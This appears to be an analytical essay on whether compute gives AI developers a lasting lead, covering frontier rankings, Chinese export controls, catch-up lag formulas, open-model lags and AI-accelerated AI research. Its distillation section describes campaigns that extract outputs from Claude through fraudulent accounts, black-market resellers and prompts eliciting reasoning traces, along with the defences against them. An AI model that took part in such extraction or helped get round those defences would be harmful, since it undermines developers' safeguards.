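First place also changes often. 心怡 counted 21 changes in 39 months, so the average stay was under two months. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed longest, at five months. The count appears to treat each model separately, so it would include any times a company replaced its own leading model. If that happened, the lead passed between companies fewer than 21 times.

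Frequent changes in which developer leads would be surprising if one developer's compute put it a year ahead, but they are much less surprising when the predicted lags are a few months or less. Developers release new models at different times, and the newest model often leads until a rival's next release, even if the rival has somewhat more compute. These changes are therefore evidence against any developer having a large lead, but they can't show that compute is unimportant.

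### SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX runs the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet on 10 November 2026 Elon Musk said that his company's next model, Grok 4.8, would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). He predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Because Musk has an incentive to praise his own models, his admission is more credible than his forecast.

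SpaceX doesn't keep all that compute for itself, which weakens this apparent counterexample. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its older data centre, Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Google rents capacity from SpaceX too. Anthropic, whose model Musk was praising, was therefore using some of the chips in the world's largest data centre. SpaceXAI also had the least compute of the five developers at the end of 2025, so the premise gave no reason to expect it to lead.

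It was not far behind, either. In August its Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps by itself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) gives both a score of 59, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), Musk rated Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5.0 but not with 5.1. The developer drew level and then slipped a version or two behind, so it is probably trailing by months, roughly as its compute in 2025 would suggest.

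Meta fits less well with the premise that more compute puts a developer ahead. At the end of 2025, its estimated compute was not far below Anthropic's, and the ranges of the two estimates overlap heavily. But in November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because Fable was tested at its highest setting, while Meta has a better model than Muse Wonder, called Muse Wonder Full. Anthropic had also added a lot of compute during 2026.

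Timing may explain part of the gap. In mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI chips were running the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram, and the company did not turn decisively to frontier models until late that year. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents in December may have run relatively few experiments in the previous two years. If so, compute still matters, but a company that buys a lot of it late does not immediately get a leading model.

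### China and the export controls

Within the United States, plentiful compute can be a result of good models as well as a cause, because a developer with good models can raise money and rent more chips. Comparing countries gives a better test in this respect, because much of China's compute shortage comes from the American government's restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers.

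Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They arrived at a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of that of Colossus 2.

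National estimates show a wide gap in compute between the United States and China. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, puts US compute at about seven times China's and the lead of US developers at six to nine months. 虎嗅网's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of American AI specialists' visits to 14 Chinese laboratories and robotics firms, puts the compute gap at eight times and the lead at six to eight months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute ratio at nine to one.

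The visitors thought the lag was surprisingly short. They argued that Chinese models should be more than two years behind under the usual scaling laws, so the laboratories must be getting four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as those laws predict. They credited a culture of openness. For example, a technique from the developer DeepSeek that shrinks a model's working memory by 93% spread through the whole Chinese industry within a year.

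The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, an eightfold shortage takes about 1.9 years to close if only the number of chips grows. But methods also improve, and Chinese developers can use new methods as soon as they learn of them. With effective compute growing 12- to 25-fold a year, as in the table, a seven- to ninefold shortage should produce a lag of about 7 to 11 months. The reported lag is at the low end of that range or slightly below it. If the actual lag were seven months and the shortage eightfold, Chinese developers would be between 1.2 and 1.9 times as efficient as American ones, a much smaller advantage than four to seven times.

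The Chinese case is therefore close to what we would expect if compute mattered a great deal and methods spread quickly, though people often cite it as evidence against the importance of compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* similarly argues that neither country can stay far ahead in methods, because companies constantly take one another's algorithmic secrets, but that the difference in compute remains.

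The calculation assumes that a country's total compute reflects what its best laboratory can use. According to 虎嗅网, more than half of China's compute is used to serve users, and many developers share the rest. If the leading Chinese laboratories have even less training compute than the national ratio suggests, they must be more efficient than calculated. Some of that efficiency may come from distilling American models, which saves the follower from repeating computation the leader has already done.

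Export controls are an imperfect experiment for other reasons too. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect an ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A company may gather enough chips to train one good model but still have too few to run parallel experiments or serve millions of customers. RAND adds that chips well suited to running models kept reaching China until shortly before the paper was written, because American officials took months to close gaps in the rules. Money is also scarcer in China. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

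The next few years should test the compute premise more severely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an even lower estimate, 1–2% of American output in 2026. Both gaps are far wider than the present gap in total compute, which suggests that China still depends heavily on foreign chips. If export controls hold, its relative shortage should grow. The premise predicts that Chinese models would then fall further behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. If Chinese models kept pace despite a much greater shortage, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

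### An entry requirement or a deciding factor

Every developer in the table has at least half a million H100-equivalents, so comparing only these five could hide an effect of compute. Similarly, height may hardly predict who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Developers could need a lot of compute to reach the frontier, even if compute doesn't determine how they rank once there.

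Statistical work on a wider range of models supports this interpretation, though it may initially seem to support a stronger one. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, to its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remainder to the individual model. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late model. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

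But the compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold between those two, and rivals at a single date are much closer together. In the regression, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If OpenAI put all of its 2.8-fold advantage over SpaceXAI into one model, a score of 80% would rise to about 85%. Other differences can easily outweigh that. Among models from the main developers, after allowing for compute, date and company, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The spread includes small and specialised models, so it is probably narrower at the frontier, but it would have to be far narrower before a 2.8-fold advantage determined the ranking.

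A developer's total compute is also a poor guide to how much compute goes into its best model. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. In 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A single training run can use a very small share of the total. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the chips that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic ran at 40% of that speed, together they would perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

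Researchers could test whether compute determines developers' rankings if they had yearly figures for each developer's research compute and the compute used to build its best model. If compute is decisive, a developer whose share of research compute rises should move up the rankings about a year later, even if it already had plenty. If compute is only an entry requirement, developers below some minimum should never reach the top, but extra compute should make little difference to those above it.

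Successful developers can afford more compute, so it matters whether the success or the compute came first. Anthropic seems to have caught up with the leading developers before it bought most of its chips. In both 2024 and 2025 its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet by May 2026 Epoch AI considered the two companies the top two in agentic coding, ahead of Google DeepMind, which had probably had more compute than Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly spending on compute soon after its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

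## How rivals catch up, and how long it takes

How long a developer stays ahead depends on the lag, which is the time a follower takes to match a capability the leader has already shown. Outsiders can measure the lag best for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The American leaders' best models are closed, so customers can use them but not download them. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies with much less compute than those leaders. If compute alone kept a company in front, these Chinese companies should be far behind.

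### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. 心怡 counts R1 as catching up in four months, but whether it caught up depends on the test. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores but did not catch up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gives a much less certain guess that o1 took ten times as much.

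DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's o1 that a reasoning model could be built. OpenAI kept its training recipe secret, but it announced that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that its scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. Rivals could then focus their experiments on an approach they knew would work. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and other athletes broke soon afterwards. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of the announcement.

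Rivals can come close to matching a system when they know only the outline of its method. When DeepMind showed in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the general design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind.

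Published methods save more work than an outline does. DeepSeek published R1's recipe, and the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists its four stages:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary language model on some worked examples of reasoning.
2. Run reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.
3. Have the model write many new answers, keep the good ones, and fine-tune on those.
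4. Run reinforcement learning again, on requests of every kind.

DeepSeek used its own algorithm, GRPO, for the reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes it more likely to give answers like those that scored above the group's average. Older methods used more compute because they needed a second neural network to estimate how good an answer should be. Once DeepSeek had published this work, OpenAI could use it as easily as any small company could.

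Papers leave a lot out, such as which experiments failed, and researchers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have gone from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France. But the leaders may gain more from these moves than they lose, because they pay more. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

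Open weights save a follower the most work. The follower can study the model's design, train the model further, or use it to train a smaller one. After DeepSeek released R1, several other Chinese companies released their weights too, and Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason. A newcomer can therefore start from roughly where the best open model stands.

Copying still takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Followers also have to find out what works. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could just copy what works. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage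 of compute, especially since leaders copy too.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. A rival that buys access to a closed model usually sees only the finished text, but it can still learn from that. It sends the teacher many prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming, saves the replies, and trains its own model to predict them token by token.

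A distiller can collect reasoning, grades and practice tasks from a rival's model as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces examples for the student model to imitate. It also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A distiller may also collect tens of thousands of tasks for its own model to practise on.

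R1 shows how much a smaller model can learn from a larger one and where it falls short. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on them. The table, based on Epoch AI's figures, gives their scores on MATH (mathematics problems), AIME (a harder mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

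| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate what distillation achieved.

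Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow skill by much more. Factual knowledge transfers poorly to small models, and so does the ability to reason across many kinds of environment. That ability usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own mistakes, so a follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training.

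OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply record it, which limits how far distillation can explain R1. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) nevertheless say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and its base model, V3. They list GPT-4o among the sources, which is possible. But they also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. That was too late to help with the R1 that rivalled o1, though those models may have helped with later versions.

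### The complaints of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into smaller models. Just Security reports that OpenAI also complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month.

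Anthropic's later counts were higher. In June it attributed 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks to Alibaba. By September it attributed more than 151 million to the company between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the figures show no sign that the earlier complaints deterred anyone.

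These counts are Anthropic's own. Moonshot denied distilling Claude to build its Kimi K3 model and credited its own architecture design. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the Chinese AI expert Tian Feng calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, also defended distillation as legitimate in a July open letter on open-weight models. According to 心怡, OpenAI signed the letter within a day, despite its own complaint about DeepSeek.

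Even accurate counts would not show how much distillation helped. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report sympathetic to the complaints, concedes that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate the gains due to those advances from the gains due to distillation.

Anthropic responded by tightening identity checks, researching ways to make Claude's replies less useful as training material, and using software that looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts from coordinated accounts. It also shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar monitoring, and advise developers to subtly alter their models' replies when they suspect distillation. But if a developer suspects the wrong customer, that customer will get worse answers without knowing why.

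A black market makes distillation hard to stop. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes intermediaries that register accounts in bulk, forge identity documents, and recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person. They resell access to Claude in China at 70% to 90% below the official price. They can afford to partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers, so a company can train on Claude's replies without sending Claude a prompt. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. Some distillers who do send prompts are hard to detect too, because the prompts come from real users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations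 through Claude and trained on its replies, as WDEZ reports.

The most reliable defence against distillation is not to sell access to the model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models featured in only one of the distillation cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But a developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue from it.

### How long catching up should take

Suppose a leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower, and trains a model that the follower cannot afford. Better methods reduce the compute needed to match that model by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the follower needs only 1/*g*^*t* of the original amount, and it can afford this once *g*^*t* equals *R*. Solving for *t* gives

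lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the calculation used above to compare American developers, except that here the follower's compute stays fixed. It also assumes that the follower can use every new method immediately.

Three of the four values of *g* in the table are the earlier estimates of 3×, 6× and 16× a year. The 16× estimate is the median in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), and the fourth value, 60×, is the weighted average in that paper's title.

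| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag with half the leader's compute | Lag with a tenth | Lag with a thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 10 months |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, so a company that goes from a tenfold to a hundredfold advantage only doubles its lead. The lag depends just as much on how fast efficiency improves, which nobody knows well. MIRI forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. For a follower with a tenth of the compute, that interval implies a lag of five months to more than three years.

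In practice followers also buy chips and distil. If a follower's compute grows fourfold a year, as it does for notable models in general, *g* rises from 6 to 24 and the follower overcomes the tenfold shortage in about 9 months instead of 15. If distillation also cuts the compute needed to a third, the lag falls to 4 to 5 months.

The formula also helps explain R1. Overcoming a tenfold compute shortage in 4.3 months would take an efficiency gain of about 600-fold a year, far above the usual estimates. But most of the compute in the guess for o1 went into GPT-4o, the older model that Epoch AI assumes OpenAI built o1 on. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 slightly outscored it that December with about a twelfth of the training compute. That gain over seven and a half months equals about 55-fold a year, which is near the top of MIRI's range. DeepSeek had therefore been catching up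 on the part that used the most compute well before o1 appeared. The reasoning stage probably took much less compute, so DeepSeek could add it quickly.

### Who gains most from a copied method

The formula gives the time a follower needs to match a model that already exists. By then the leader will have a better one, perhaps built with the follower's own ideas. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI and compute, argues that copying favours whoever has the most compute. A method that beats the established one with little compute will usually do better still with more. A small company that invented such a method would need a huge data centre to exploit it fully. Nesov estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build, so companies that already own such campuses would have plenty of time to copy the method and apply it at greater scale.

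Reasoning models fit this account. All the main developers adopted them within months, and R1 brought DeepSeek close to the frontier but not into the lead. The account also agrees with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest efficiency gains grow with scale.

Nesov's argument is weaker if the best models do not need the largest campuses, and Anthropic's relatively small training runs in 2026 suggest that many strong models do not. It also assumes that the large companies find out how the new method works. Even if the argument is right, it only explains why newcomers rarely overtake the leaders. Several companies already have large enough campuses, and each can copy the others, so the argument implies a small group of lasting leaders, not a single winner.

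### Measured lags

In the most systematic estimate, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which it developed from the work of Ho and colleagues. For each day of that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

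"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Each score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When it instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. But the margins of error overlap so much that Kimi K2.6 might have been level with a newer model.

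Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at nearly the same figure, 4.4 months, from different data. Mozilla fitted trends to the time horizons of open and closed models, as measured by METR, and compared them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, so the agreement with Epoch AI is reassuring but not precise.

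The estimated lag depends on which models are compared and when. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds a lag of only 3.4 months for the open model GLM-5.2. It uses a different index from Epoch AI's and measures each lag on the day a new model comes out, when the follower is closest. Epoch AI's daily average also includes the weeks in which closed models improve and no new open model appears. Epoch AI finds a longer lag between countries than between open and closed models, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and a range of four to fourteen. This is partly because some of the best open models in the earlier years, such as Meta's Llama, were American.

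Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, or train on the test questions by accident. Private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, make this harder. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure could be slightly too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's scores. But a difference of this size suggests that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. More specialised tests also show lags longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

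Release dates understate how far rivals lag because they leave out models the leader has finished but not released. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, a rival that matches it in August is four months behind the release but seven months behind the finished model. Followers have unreleased models too, so the error partly cancels out, but Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

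### Whether followers are getting faster

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find that open models are catching up with closed ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. In each era, a company takes the lead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it did so and close the gap. For each era, they chose the main models and a set of benchmarks typical of the time, ran most of the tests themselves, and combined the results into one score. In each new era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before.

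Dividing the history into eras avoids judging a 2023 model by tests made for 2026. But three eras give only two halvings to generalise from, and the result depends on where the eras begin and which models and benchmarks represent them. Measurements are also least reliable just after a new era begins. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, benchmarks shift focus every 12 to 18 months, and researchers get better at measuring a kind of capability the longer the industry works on it.

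Other evidence suggests that the lag has grown. Epoch AI's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The comparison of public and private benchmarks found that the lag was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and grew afterwards. These findings are compatible with those of Cloutier and colleagues, who measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of an era. Followers can match that first model sooner in each era without getting closer to the leader's latest model, because the leader keeps releasing better ones.

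### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months does not show how much more the leading model can do. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every *d* months, a follower that is *L* months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. When the closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the open model can complete tasks of about 7 hours. If the length doubled every 2.75 months instead, the same lag would mean a threefold difference, and the open model could complete only 4-hour tasks. Customers would then have more reason to prefer the leader, even though the lag in months had not changed.

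The gap can also close without any change in the leader's pace. Mozilla's trend for open models is a doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But this estimate extends two simple fits a long way, and a follower that depends partly on copying should slow down as it has less left to copy. Still, the capability gap has narrowed at times. On Epoch AI's index, it averaged 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. SCSP puts Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163, a gap of 5 points.

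For a company that hopes to stay ahead, the rate of progress matters as much as the lag. At the current pace, a rival that lags by 4.4 months is less than one doubling behind in the length of tasks its AI can complete. If that length doubled every month, a rival with the same lag could only complete tasks about 1/21 as long as the leader's.

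## Whether AI that does AI research would make a lead permanent

Followers have caught up within months, but so far the companies they were chasing have relied on people for most of their research. People change jobs and publish papers, and no company can hire ten thousand good researchers in a month. A company whose AI did the research would be harder to catch. Its best researcher would be an unreleased model that rivals could not hire, and each improved model would be better at developing the next. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

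*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the extreme case, in which better software alone compresses several years of AI progress into one. Economic and military power might then become much more concentrated in a few companies or nations. In this section, "the leader" means a company, except in discussions of China.

### The growth model of research

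Economists usually describe research with an equation for how fast knowledge improves. Let *A* be the quality of a company's algorithms and *R* its research effort. In Whitfill and Wu's version,

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *R*^λ.

The left side is the rate at which the algorithms improve, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The exponent λ is at most 1 because some researchers may repeat each other's work, in which case twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of equation for technology in general.

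The two exponents combine into a single returns parameter,

*r* = λ/(1 − φ).

If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, the algorithms eventually improve at *r* times that rate. If *r* is 2 and effort grows 10% a year, the algorithms eventually improve about 20% a year.

If AI replaces the researchers, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because algorithms that are twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of the AI on a fixed number of chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(φ + λ − 1). It rises over time only if φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same as *r* being greater than 1. Each doubling of *A* then takes less time than the one before, producing an intelligence explosion. If *r* is exactly 1, progress stays exponential. If *r* is below 1, the growing AI workforce doesn't make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows down.

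Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI research. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, who concluded from imperfect, mixed evidence that *r* may exceed 1.

The model also assumes that AI can do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency let a company run more AI labour on each chip, while gains in capability shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so if a company ran ten thousand copies of a model that writes excellent code but chooses experiments badly, people would still have to choose the experiments, and their speed would limit the research. An explosion therefore requires models that can take over the remaining human tasks, as well as more copies of them.

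### Adding compute as a second input

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, proposes this rule of thumb for AI companies:

research effort = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour here includes both people and AI, and compute means research compute. If AI labour grows while research compute stays fixed, only labour, with its weight of 0.55, adds to research input. Progress then accelerates only if φ + 0.55λ exceeds 1, which requires *r* to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

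The table shows how much this matters, assuming no duplication (λ = 1) and a first doubling of algorithmic efficiency in six months, roughly the pace of recent years.

| *r* | Fifth doubling, if AI labour is the only input | Fifth doubling, with research compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | 28 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 1 month | 3 months |

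With *r* = 2, the shortage of compute turns an explosion into roughly exponential growth. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and considers both 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute and the reverse somewhat plausible. For an explosion, *r* would have to exceed 1.4 in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

Greenblatt's formula also converts gains in productivity into gains in progress. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive. If that meant everybody worked four times as fast, research would go 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast. He doubted the fourfold figure and put the real one at about 1.55.

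### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

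METR found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to about two years of progress in one. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

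METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

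Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80% figure is the hardest to check, since Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that rivals could copy part of what makes it fast.

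Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation. A rival that judges the leader by its products may therefore not notice that the leader is pulling away.

### How large the speed-up in research would have to be

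Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, works backwards from METR's result. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. A company that finds ideas faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so the required increase in labour might now be about tenfold.

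Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate, but self-reports of this kind tend to be too high. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

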